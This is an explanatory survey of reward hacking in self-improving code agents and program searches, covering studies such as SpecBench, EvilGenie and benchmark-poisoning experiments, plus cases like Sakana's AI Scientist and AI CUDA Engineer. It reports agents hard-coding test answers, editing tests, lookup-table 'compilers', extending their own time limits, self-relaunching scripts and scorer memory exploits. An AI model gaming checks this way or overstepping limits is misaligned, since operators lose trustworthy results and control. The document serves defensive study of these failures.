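A search can get a misleading score without tampering with its scorer, by finding programs that do well on a quick test but badly in the use the test is meant to represent. A group at Weco AI, a company that builds search agents, measured how often this happens in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026). The full study is an appendix to *SpecBench*, a larger study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026).

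The GPU part of the first study used 43 tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark in which a model rewrites a small GPU program, called a kernel, to make it faster. The search received the speedup measured with the kernel running alone. Afterwards, the researchers tested whether the kernel made a full training job faster. The algorithm part used ten problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of contest problems in areas such as scheduling and packing. The search received its score on a limited set of cases, and the researchers checked the result on the full hidden set. They counted an optimization as reward hacking if the visible score improved but the hidden one didn't, or if a kernel failed in the training job.

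Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every task in five configurations, with three trials of 100 steps, for a total of 2,385 runs. By the study's definition, 73.8% of the GPU optimizations and 46.8% of the algorithm optimizations were reward hacking. Without any countermeasure, GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest GPU rate, at 70.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest, at 84.0%. On the algorithm problems, GPT-5.1-Codex had the highest rate, at 55.7%, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 33.3%. Ten problems are too few for a firm ranking, but the reversal is a reason not to treat either rate as a fixed trait of the model.

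Longer searches made the problem worse. On the GPU tasks, the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after ten steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that most of the legitimate improvements come from the early steps, and that later steps increasingly produce gains that exist only in the test.

The 73.8% classed as "reward hacking" is best read as the share of visible improvements that failed to carry over, whatever the reason. Some edits clearly exploit the test, such as those that turn off calculations that training needs or handle only the array sizes that the test uses. But a legitimate kernel can also meet the definition. If an operation takes 2% of training time, a kernel that makes it twice as fast should speed up training by about 1%. With a random measurement error of 1%, roughly one such kernel in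 six will show no gain and count as a hack.

The other four configurations tested a countermeasure called retrospection. At certain points, the model reviewed the history of its search and judged whether it was exploiting the test. If it found that it was, the finding was included in later prompts, but the score stayed the same.

| When the model reviewed its search | GPU tasks | Algorithm problems |
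|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each improvement in the visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

A review after 15% of steps cut the rate on the GPU tasks by 17 points, but reviews after 10% or 20% of steps didn't help. Each GPU figure comes from about 390 runs, so a 17-point difference is too large to be simple sampling error. But an operator can't rely on a benefit that disappears when reviews are slightly more or less frequent. The most effective setting on the GPU tasks was also the worst on the algorithm problems. STOP's warning had the same basic limitation, because it was a request to the model to behave differently while the search kept rewarding the old behavior.

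### Large programs and narrow tests

*SpecBench* extends the comparison to whole programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent sees a written specification and tests that mostly check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a hidden test joins tables, groups the rows and filters the groups in one query. Zhao and colleagues define the gap as

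Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but the gap was often large. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points with each of three search methods. The worst-case gap was 21 points among tasks with a reference solution under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those above 25,000 lines. Reference solution length explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, so some short tasks also have sizable gaps.

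In one run, the agent, OpenAI's Codex, had to write a C compiler. An early program was a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later program was a 2,900-line table of results that the agent had obtained by running the visible test programs through the machine's ordinary compiler. This program recognized each visible test and returned the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it over the real compiler.

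An access rule could not easily have stopped this, because the agent was allowed to read the visible tests and needed a working C compiler to build its own. Hidden inputs exposed the table immediately, but they were used only after the search had finished. If the search had used some of them to choose between the two programs, the real compiler would have won by 43 points.

Deliberate exploits of this kind were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces didn't work together. One database program built this way passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

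When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to nine on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. They think richer tests help an agent that can do the work but lacks feedback on what to fix, and can widen the gap when the work is too hard for it.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that Claude had written under human supervision and that nobody had optimized against the *SpecBench* tests. It still had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs that a C compiler should reject. Of the 299 hidden tests, 61 check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs, whereas the visible tests check ordinary language features. A compiler that handled every valid program but never rejected an invalid one would fail those 61 tests and have a gap of about 20 points if it passed every visible test.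 A gap of that size on this task may therefore mean only that the visible tests omitted a requirement.

### Test files within reach

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, looked for the shortcuts directly. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, and gave each agent a folder with the problem, a solution file, the test cases and the testing script. The agent could edit all of these files and had ten minutes. It didn't know that the researchers had held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten.

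On nine problems, the tests either accepted only one of several correct answers or contradicted the problem statement. The other 145 problems had no known fault.

| Behavior on the 145 sound problems | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote test answers into the solution | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Edited the tests before finishing | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
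| Used a shortcut that works only for some inputs | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted test files after passing | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

Only one of these 435 runs edited the testing script before the final test. Gemini CLI changed how the script handled input and output, and the edit also removed the time limit. Its solution was correct under the original script, so it gained nothing from the change. The five deletions didn't affect the score either, and Gabor and colleagues attribute them to training that teaches the model to clean up its own test files. A detector that flags every changed file would find all six cases, but none produced a false success.

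On the nine faulty problems, Codex wrote test answers into its solution four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. The sample is tiny, but they did this much more often than on the sound problems. Some of the faulty problems were almost impossible to pass without cheating. Leaving broken tests in a scorer therefore encourages cheating as well as producing wrong scores.

EvilGenie also evaluated the use of held-out tests, which the Weco AI studies depend on. Fourteen solutions passed all visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Human reviewers found that seven of these had hard-coded answers and three used incomplete shortcuts. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an unusual case. Another three shortcuts, all by Claude Code, passed both the visible and hidden tests because neither set covered the inputs on which they would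 have failed.

Passing the visible tests isn't a reliable filter either, because at least two of Claude Code's attempts to hard-code answers on sound problems failed those tests. A study that examined only passing programs would have missed them.

Language models that read the solutions did better than the hidden tests. On the sound problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known cases. The whole data set contained only 12 confirmed cases, and the researchers only spot-checked the solutions that no method had flagged. On the faulty problems, GPT-5 missed two cases. It couldn't see the test cases, so code written to match a wrong test probably looked like an ordinary mistake.

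### Selecting agents on hidden scores

A search can use hidden tests to choose its agents as well as to check the final result. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a self-modifying system built this way at Weco AI. Each research agent works on tasks and sees only the visible scores. An outer loop rewrites the agent's code and keeps a rewrite only if the agent's solutions score better on hidden data. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the changes, and Gemini 3 Flash powered the agents under test.

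In eight days, the outer loop tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on GPU kernel tasks that had not been used to select the rewrites, and checked whether the speedups held up in three kinds of training job. The original agent hacked the reward on 55% of 38 kernel-and-job pairs, an agent from the middle of the run on 39%, and the final agent on 32%. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years also did so on 39%.

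That is a fall from 21 pairs to 12, which is suggestive for one run but not conclusive. The final agent's lead over the engineers' agent is only three pairs. The experiment also has no comparison run that selected agents on visible scores, so the hidden scores may not be the cause. The final agent reminds the model in every code-writing prompt that a hidden test will score the solution, and that alone may have changed the model's behavior. The agent also penalizes unusually high scores to avoid picking a lucky solution, but Srikanth and colleagues replayed the later runs and found that the penalty had never changed which solution the agent chose, so it wasn't responsible.

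The final agent also changed the scoring. In one task, the hidden scoring script crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the agent's code included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues found it interesting that the system repaired the evaluation rather than exploiting it.

The repair was sensible, but it meant code from the search could affect the hidden scorer. The same access could have allowed a harmful change, and selection would have depended on the resulting score in both cases. If earlier agents lost points to the crash and later ones didn't, part of the later agents' gain comes from the scorer, and the earlier agents need to be re-scored.

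### Why the rates differ so much

The experiments' figures range from 0.12% to 84%, partly because they measure different stages of the same process. A program may attempt a shortcut, the shortcut may work, and the search may then select it. The gap between visible and hidden scores appears at the end of this process and also includes failures by programs that did not attempt a shortcut.

| Experiment | Stage measured | Result |
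|---|---|---|
| STOP, sandbox setting | Attempts in program text that nobody ran | 0.12–0.46% of rewrites |
| STOP, resource limits | Successes that the search selected | Observed, no rate |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, hallucination | Success against a detector | One agent removed the markers |
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | Visible gains without hidden gains | 73.8% on GPU tasks, 46.8% on algorithm problems |
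| *SpecBench* | Gap between visible and hidden pass rates | Up to 100 points on the longest tasks |
| EvilGenie | Hard-coded answers and edited tests, successful or not | 0.7–2.1% of runs on sound problems |
| AIDE² | Visible gains without hidden gains, after selection on other hidden tests | 55% at the start, 32% at the end |

A low attempt rate is little reassurance if the search selects on a score that an attempt can raise, because rare attempts can still make up most of the programs selected. Suppose a run like the one with the C compiler produces 50 programs and only one is a lookup table. The attempt rate is 2%, but the operator receives the lookup table because it has the highest visible score, and the gap for the run is 97 points.

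How often a model hacks its reward also depends on the task. Gabor and colleagues cite results for OpenAI's o3 from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The model hacked the reward in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, another set of tasks. An operator therefore can't assume that either rate will hold in a new search, even with the same model. To estimate the risk, the operator has to log blocked attempts in that search, inspect the programs it selects, and re-score them on cases that weren't used in the search.

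## Experiments on poisoned benchmarks and inherited faults

Nobody wrote the tests in those experiments to mislead the search, but an attacker could. A sandbox would give little protection, because the operator has to let the benchmark in. A self-modifying agent keeps the changes that raise its score, so a poisoned benchmark could teach it a harmful habit. The agent could still have that habit when the operator takes it out of the sandbox to write code for real use, even if it never made a forbidden connection or opened a forbidden file.

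### Thompson's compiler

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes an inherited fault in a C compiler. A compiler turns source code into a program that a machine can run, and it is often written in the language it compiles, so an existing version can compile the next one. Thompson modified a C compiler to recognize two programs. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password that he knew. When it compiled the C compiler, it added both modifications to the result. He could then delete the modifications from the source code, and every compiler built from the clean source with the modified compiler would still have them.

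*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) credits Karger and Schell with the first public description of the problem. Thompson also tried the attack on colleagues. According to *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023), another Unix group copied the modified compiler and became suspicious only because a bug in Thompson's code made it grow each time it compiled itself.

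A self-modifying coding agent is in a similar position, since each version writes the next. Its code and prompts are readable text, so a fault is easier to find than in a compiled program. But people would have to read that text, which changes in every generation.

### Clean and poisoned task sets

Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, tested whether a benchmark alone can plant a fault in a self-modifying agent. They assume that the first agent is clean and that the attacker controls the tasks and the scoring but can't tamper with the agent, the software around it or the language model. The attacker might publish a new benchmark or circulate an altered copy of a known one.

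The main fault is a familiar one, in which code skips a routine security check when it connects to a server. Roesner and Kohno wrote two sets of five similar Python exercises, a clean set that secure code could pass and a poisoned set that rewarded insecure code. They let agents evolve on one of the sets, then gave them ten tasks that neither required nor suggested the fault. Each agent solved every task three times, producing 30 solutions.

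The experiments targeted the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). SICA follows a single line of descent and improves by editing the instructions in its coding agent's prompt. Three language-model reviewers, each with a different prompt, examine every change before it takes effect.

| System | Model | Generations | Insecure solutions after poisoned runs | After clean runs |
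|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 12 | 0/30, 0/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 12 | 30/30, 30/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 0/30, 0/30 | None reported |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 4 | 30/30, 30/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 30/30 | None reported |
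| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 30/30, 30/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |

Each figure is for one evolved agent. In the seven runs where the attack worked, that agent was also the one a user would have taken from the search. The candidates ran in Docker containers, and the attack did not require escaping them.

The habit also carried over to larger tasks in which the connection was a minor detail, such as looking up a city's coordinates. When the only sign of a secure connection was an address in the task, the contaminated agents left out the check in 10 to 15 of 15 solutions, while the original agents never left it out. The contaminated agents' code still worked, so an ordinary functional test would have passed it.

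One particular agent produced 30 insecure solutions out of 30, which shows that it is consistent. This is weaker evidence of how often an attack would succeed, because each combination had at most two poisoned runs. Two successes in two attempts are compatible, at the usual 5% level, with a true success rate as low as 22%. Every task in the poisoned set also encouraged the same fault. Roesner and Kohno leave open whether a few poisoned tasks in a large ordinary benchmark would have any effect.

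### Where the attack failed

The result for the Darwin Gödel Machine needs the biggest qualification. In preliminary experiments, the original system never produced the kind of tool the attack needed, so Roesner and Kohno removed the request for general improvements from an internal prompt and encouraged tools that generate reusable code. An attacker who controls only the benchmark couldn't have made these changes. The request for general improvements seems to have protected the original system, although it wasn't written for security.

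Even with the altered prompt, results varied by model. In one of its two poisoned runs, gpt-oss-120b wrote a tool that produced insecure code by default, but the agent never used the tool on the neutral tasks. Sonnet 4.5 made the secure version the default in its tools, but it wrote insecure code every time in SICA and Hyperagents, so a model's resistance to poisoning may depend on the system it runs in. The comparison between systems is imperfect because several models were too weak to run SICA or Hyperagents.

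Other faults were harder to plant. Roesner and Kohno dropped three after inexpensive trials on the altered Darwin Gödel Machine. In some of these trials the model already wrote the fault on clean tasks, and in others it proposed a safe version. They tested another fault, a hidden way to retrieve extra records, in nine full poisoned runs across the three systems. Only one run produced an agent known to write that fault on neutral tasks, in 12 of 30 solutions.

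Two later attempts were more successful. A fault that skips the check of a digital signature appeared in 43 of 48 neutral solutions from the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, 35 of 48 from Hyperagents and 15 of 48 from SICA. Unsafe loading of configuration files appeared in all 30 solutions from the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, 23 of 30 from Hyperagents and 9 of 30 from SICA, although Hyperagents and SICA used a less dangerous form of it. These results make it unlikely that the first fault was a unique accident, but they come from single runs and don't give a rate for faults in general.

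### Evolution after the poison is gone

An operator who discovers a bad benchmark might replace it and let the search continue. Roesner and Kohno tried this with one contaminated agent from each system, for four to ten more generations.

| Tasks in the continued run | Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned set | 29/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |
| Clean set | 28/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
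| Security-focused benchmark | 27/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| Set designed against this fault | 8/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |

The clean set had no effect because insecure code also passes its tests, so the score did not favor agents that had stopped writing it.

The failure of the security-focused benchmark is more worrying. This benchmark was CWEval, which tests code for both function and security, with an added task for this fault. The contaminated agents often wrote safe code for that task because it didn't mention a secure connection, so they had little pressure to change. SICA's agent reached a perfect score on the benchmark but still wrote the fault in all 30 neutral solutions.

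The rate fell only when tasks penalized the fault under the same cues as the poisoned set, and an operator can't write such tasks without already knowing the fault. Even with those tasks, only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. SICA kept a conditional version of it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool next to the unsafe one. Restoring a version from before the contamination is therefore a better plan than trying to train the fault away.

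### Reviewers under pressure from the score

SICA's three reviewers failed to stop the attack. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three endorsed making the insecure behavior universal, and their objections were about complexity and testing. In the Sonnet 4.5 run, the agent that writes the changes recognized the instruction as a security problem and proposed softening it. The reviewers asked for simpler wording, and the instruction stayed in place.

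Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer with instructions to veto insecure changes. In the first generation, it approved the change as acceptable in a test environment, and half of the neutral solutions were insecure. In the next generation, it objected, and all of the neutral solutions were safe. One run of two generations can't establish how reliable such a reviewer is, but the first approval shows why the veto should come from a program that doesn't use the benchmark score, rather than from another reviewer in a discussion about how to raise it.

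### Where a benchmark comes from

Before a search, the operator should record each benchmark's publisher, version and license to change it, and compute a fingerprint of every file. The fingerprint can reveal that a copy of a known benchmark was altered, but not that the original was harmful, so someone also has to look at what the tests reward. They can start by running ordinary security scanners on the reference solutions. A more direct check is to write secure solutions for a sample of tasks and see whether they pass. If secure code fails, the operator should find out why before any agent trains on the task.

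The record should cover everything that arrives with the tasks. Roesner and Kohno found that the containers for the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents held the exercises' version history, which included the hidden tests and reference solutions. Sonnet 4.5 found and used them in preliminary runs. The Hyperagents developers confirmed the leak and the proposed fix of removing the history.

Roesner and Kohno also suggest that operators add their own tasks to any external benchmark, to reward properties that must not be lost. Performance on these tasks needs to be a requirement, not just part of an average score, or a large gain on the poisoned tasks could outweigh a loss on the operator's tasks.

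### Recording descent

When an audit finds a fault in one agent, the operator has to find out where it came from. Yu and Cui (2026), in *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, measured how hard this is without records. They simulated groups of three to seven coding agents that copied functions from each other, planted an unsafe change, and later tried to identify which agent and version had introduced it.

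Searching for the most similar code traced the fault correctly in 20.9% of 158 cases, because agents had rewritten what they copied. Searching for the earliest unsafe version was correct in 42.4%, because unrelated agents sometimes had the same fault first. The best method was correct in 96.8%. It puts a suspected source's version of the function into the faulty program, checks whether the program behaves the same way on a fixed set of inputs, and repeats the search from each source it finds. Yu and Cui refined the method on those cases, but it also solved all 34 cases in a new set. The planted faults were simpler than many real ones would be.

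An operator who records each agent's ancestry can look up most of this instead of inferring it. For each new agent, the host should store the parent, the change, the model, the benchmark version and every archive entry or shared note that the parent read while writing the change. Recording only the parents would miss faults that spread through shared material. *EVOMAL* (2026) reports that harmful code can pass between generations in skills that an agent writes and stores for later use.

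Go's developers build each release of the compiler with an earlier release, in a chain that goes back to a version written in C, so anyone can repeat the chain and compare the result. A host can likewise rebuild an agent by applying the recorded changes to the first version in order. If the result matches the agent in use, the agent contains no unrecorded change, but rebuilding also reproduces any harmful change in the record.

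### Which agents to discard

Suppose a search has produced nine agents, with A as the first:

```
A
├── B
│   ├── D
│   │   ├── G
│   │   └── H
│   └── E
└── C
    └── F   (also copied a tool from D)
        └── I
```

B wrote D after working on a new task set that turned out to be poisoned. All the other changes came from work on older, clean tasks. C wrote F after reading D's entry in the archive, and gave F one of D's tools. An audit then found insecure code from D and G, while the other seven agents passed.

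| Rule | Agents removed | Suspect agents left |
|---|---|---|
| Remove agents that fail the audit | D, G | F, H, I |
| Remove D and its descendants by parent | D, G, H | F, I |
| Remove everything derived from the poisoned tasks, by any route | D, F, G, H, I | None on record |

The last rule is the right one because H may have the fault and show it only on tasks with a certain wording, and I may have inherited the copied tool. The operator keeps A, B, C and E, and resumes the damaged branches from B and C. If work on the poisoned tasks had also contributed to E, the operator would have to discard it too, whatever its audit result.

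To restore B, the operator has to restore the notes and memory it had at the time as well as its code, since a memory shared by all branches could bring the fault back. The operator also has to bar the removed agents from becoming parents and discard all scores from the poisoned tasks. In Roesner and Kohno's seven successful runs, the contaminated agent had a perfect score on those tasks, so a search that kept the scores would select it again.

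The removed agents should be quarantined rather than deleted, so that nobody can run them or draw on them. In 135 of Yu and Cui's cases, the fault came from another agent. When they withheld that agent's archive, their method identified a wrong agent in 128 cases and reported no outside source in the other seven. Deleting the source of one fault could therefore lead a later investigation to the wrong agent.

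This procedure follows from how faults spread, but little experimental evidence shows that it works. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed hundreds of papers and found few tests of repairs to descendants or of what happens when adaptation resumes. They point out that one working path is enough to prove an attack, whereas recovery has to address every place where the fault could become active again.

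### Checks before an agent leaves the sandbox

The last chance to catch an inherited fault before it leaves the system is when the operator exports an agent. A reviewer should then compare the agent's code, prompts and stored notes with those of its last approved ancestor. In SICA and Hyperagents, the main fault was an instruction in plain English. Roesner and Kohno expect ordinary code analysis to find it easily, but subtler faults would be harder to find.

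The operator should also have the agent write code for neutral tasks, scan the code and compare the results with the first agent's. If an agent writes a fault in 10% of its solutions, there is a 96% chance that 30 independent solutions will reveal it. At a rate of 1%, the chance is only 26%.

The wording of these tasks matters as much as their number. Agents with the signature fault wrote safe code whenever a task's name referred to authentication or verification, so a test made up of such tasks would have missed the fault. The fault in server connections was less predictable, and one contaminated Hyperagents agent left out the check even when the task's name specified a secure connection. A useful test set therefore describes ordinary jobs in varied language and does not mention security in most of them.

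Rolling back a search doesn't repair code that a contaminated agent has already delivered. Roesner and Kohno knew of no production use of the three systems. They write that if they had known of any, they would have had to consider notifying everyone whose software came from a possibly contaminated agent. An operator can notify those people only with a record of which exported agent wrote which code.

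## Case reports of exploited scorers and limits

Roesner and Kohno planted the fault they were looking for, but most of the operators in the cases below expected no fault, and several noticed one only because a score was implausibly good. The damage from a false score depends on how the operator uses it. In a program search, a false score makes a faulty program the parent of later ones but leaves the language model unchanged. In model training, it changes the model, so the behavior can return in other tasks. In an agent evaluation, it only makes the published result wrong.

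### Cases before language models

Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, from the early 1980s, was a self-modifying program search made up of heuristics, short rules that proposed new concepts and new heuristics. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery. One newly generated heuristic climbed almost to the maximum worth, and at first Lenat couldn't see why. It was finding discoveries that already had a high worth and adding its own name to their lists of discoverers.

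That list was scoring data, and any heuristic could write to it. The heuristics also had access to the rest of Eurisko's code, so they could have changed any safeguard Lenat added there. He therefore protected a small part of the code from them, much as later systems protect a separate scorer.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects similar stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. Three of the stories concern GenProg, a program search that repairs faulty software. It changes the code without a language model and scores each version by the tests it passes.

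In one case, GenProg had to repair a sorting program, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. The scorer should also have checked that every input number was in the output.

In another case, the score measured how close a program's output came to the expected output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One program had deleted the files, and the scorer gave every program full marks when the expected output was missing. Denying programs write access to the files would have prevented the deletion, and treating a missing file as a failure would have kept it from raising scores.

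The last of the three cases involved a limit on processor time. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, and a sleeping program uses no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them.

Hidden tests can fail in a similar way if they differ from normal use. Charles Ofria was studying programs that copy themselves and wanted to eliminate every mutation that made them copy faster. His system measured each mutant in a separate test environment, but copying rates eventually rose. The test always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same distribution as the normal ones. The programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up copying, so some passed the test by luck. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any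 program that copied faster than its ancestors.

None of these programs could have understood that it was being tested, so the cases are good evidence that exploits need no intent. It is hard to estimate from them how often exploits occur, because Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for being striking, and nobody counted the uneventful runs.

### Limits in editable code

In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI described the AI Scientist, in which a language model proposes research ideas, edits and runs experiment code, and writes up the results. It is a research agent rather than a program search in the narrow sense, but it also runs unreviewed code. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it edited the experiment's script so that the script relaunched itself, and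 the number of processes grew until someone intervened. A third run saved a checkpoint at every training step and used nearly a terabyte of storage.

Sakana acknowledged that the system had very little sandboxing. The standard remedies are for the host to stop the experiment when time runs out, cap the number of processes and set a disk quota. Editing a time limit in the script then has no effect, because the host enforces its own. GenProg's sleeping programs needed a different fix because the limit measured the wrong thing, even though the programs couldn't change it.

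### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana's next case was the AI CUDA Engineer, a program search for faster GPU kernels that the company announced in February 2025. Language models first translated an operation from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, into a kernel for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. The search then prompted the models for a better kernel, giving them up to five earlier ones that had passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest. The system could also use archived kernels as examples for other tasks, so a kernel that passed because of a scoring fault could have influenced searches on unrelated operations.

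*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that its system found a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch's own for 186 of the 250 KernelBench tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times. For a few operations, the reported speedup was 50 times or more. The news report *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) put the larger speedups in its headline.

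Sakana also published more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified, so outsiders could run them. One outside check found that a kernel with a claimed 150-fold speedup was three times slower than PyTorch.

The scorer let kernels reuse memory that still held the correct answer, so a kernel that did no work could pass the correctness check and also score as extremely fast.

Sakana had issued a correction by February 24, four days after the date on the paper. A page of personal notes on Scrapbox, *AI CUDA Engineer*, preserves much of the text. Sakana thanked the readers who had tested the kernels and admitted that a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" had let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and that the system could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks. It said it had strengthened the scorer, apologized, and promised revised results.

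Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published those results in September in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a revised system with newer models on 200 of the KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 times when they left out the tasks they considered contaminated. Their appendix lists 88 such tasks.

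Two kernels from the excluded tasks show what "contaminated" means. One multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. KernelBench's PyTorch version used general matrix multiplication, which, with 1,000 rows, does 1,000 multiplications for each entry of the result, 999 of them by zero. The new kernel did only the useful one and was 51 times faster. The other task included a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The list had only one number, so its share was 1 whatever the input, and the steps after the softmax only turned that 1 into another constant. The new kernel for this task was 124 times faster, and its source code still contains the long calculation before the softmax, but the result never reaches the output.

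Lange and colleagues present both kernels as cheating, yet both give the right answer to the task as written. The tasks were at fault, and isolating the scorer wouldn't have changed either result, since neither kernel touched it. One very large speedup can also dominate an average. A single 124-fold result adds about 0.6 to the mean of 200 tasks.

The lower figure, 1.49, doesn't cleanly separate real speedups from false ones either. About 60 of the 88 tasks were on the list only because a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had judged the PyTorch version inefficient. Some kernels on those tasks may contain real improvements, and a kernel on one of the remaining 112 tasks could still be false. The February median of 1.52 also remains uncorrected, because the September figures come from a new search rather than a rescoring of the old kernels. A few absurd results hardly move a median, so 1.52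 may have been less misleading than the 50-fold claims, but the new run can't show whether it was.

The September paper also introduced a benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several inputs and starting states. On this benchmark, the search sped up forward passes, the computations that produce a network's output, by up to 2.5 times. Kernels for two simple operations lost their speed advantage on input sizes that the search hadn't used, while kernels for a more complex block kept theirs.

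The old archive was still in use more than a year later, when Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) compared their own system at Nvidia with it in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*. They used a language model to check the archive's correctness labels. For each of 59 problems, the model reviewed the fastest kernel marked as correct and, if it rejected that kernel, went on to the next-fastest.

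### Faults in scoring GPU kernels

Sakana's memory fault is one of several that are common in this field. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from Scaling Intelligence Lab, the Stanford group behind the benchmark, describes four common ways kernels score well without doing the intended work. It also corrects weaknesses in the tasks. The table lists the four exploits first, then the weaknesses in the tasks and their inputs.

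| Fault | Effect on the score | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The program calls a ready-made library | The answer is correct, but the search has written no kernel | Record which kernels run on the GPU and reject programs that run none of their own |
| The program contains a new kernel but never calls it | A check of the source code finds a kernel | Use the same record of what ran |
| The kernel does nothing and returns leftover memory | The memory still holds the correct answer | Run the candidate first, in its own process |
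| The clock stops before the GPU has finished | The measured time leaves out part of the work | Wait for all GPU work before stopping the clock |
| The problem is too small | Start-up time hides the kernel's real speed | Enlarge the problem until it takes 1 to 15 ms |
| The correct output hardly depends on the input | A constant passes the correctness check | Rewrite the task |
| All inputs follow the same distribution | Errors on other inputs go unnoticed | Draw inputs from several distributions |
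| The task keeps hidden state between calls | An earlier run can affect a later one | Pass the state in and out explicitly |

Hari and colleagues use Nvidia's profiler to record which kernels a program runs, and they reject the program only if every recorded kernel belongs to a library. A program could therefore pass by running one trivial kernel of its own and using library kernels for the rest.

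Problem size changed drastically for some tasks. One simple operation originally took 0.013 ms and now takes 6.97 ms. If start-up took 10 of the original 13 microseconds, a kernel that did the remaining work twice as fast would have shown a speedup of only 13%.

Scaling Intelligence Lab also recommends comparing each measured time with the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. An Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the calculation takes at least 0.138 ms. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 ms, but the two can overlap, so the lower limit for the whole task is 0.138 ms. If a kernel appears to finish sooner, either it skipped work or the measurement is wrong.

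This check catches exploits that nobody has thought of, because it doesn't depend on how they work, but it catches only large ones. If a correct kernel takes 0.230 ms at 60% of the hardware's peak speed, a version that skips a third of the work takes 0.153 ms. That version looks 1.5 times as fast but is still slower than the hardware's minimum time of 0.138 ms, so it passes the check.

Hari and colleagues therefore combine the limit with a language-model reviewer, which receives an estimate of the work the kernel has to do. They reject times more than 10% below the limit, a margin that allows for measurement noise. Without their filters, the reported speedups would have been up to 1.9 times as high. They also found that once an agent had gamed the scorer in one attempt, the exploit tended to carry over to later attempts. The checks ran only after the search ended, so they could not redirect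 those attempts.

Wafer, a company that evaluates model-written kernels, found one that used more of the GPU's shared memory than was available and read whatever lay beyond the end. Wafer now compares the results of repeated runs bit by bit and clears cached memory between timed runs. The comparison catches such reads when the stray data changes between runs, but it would pass a kernel that read the same leftover answer every time. It could also fail a correct kernel that adds numbers in a varying order.

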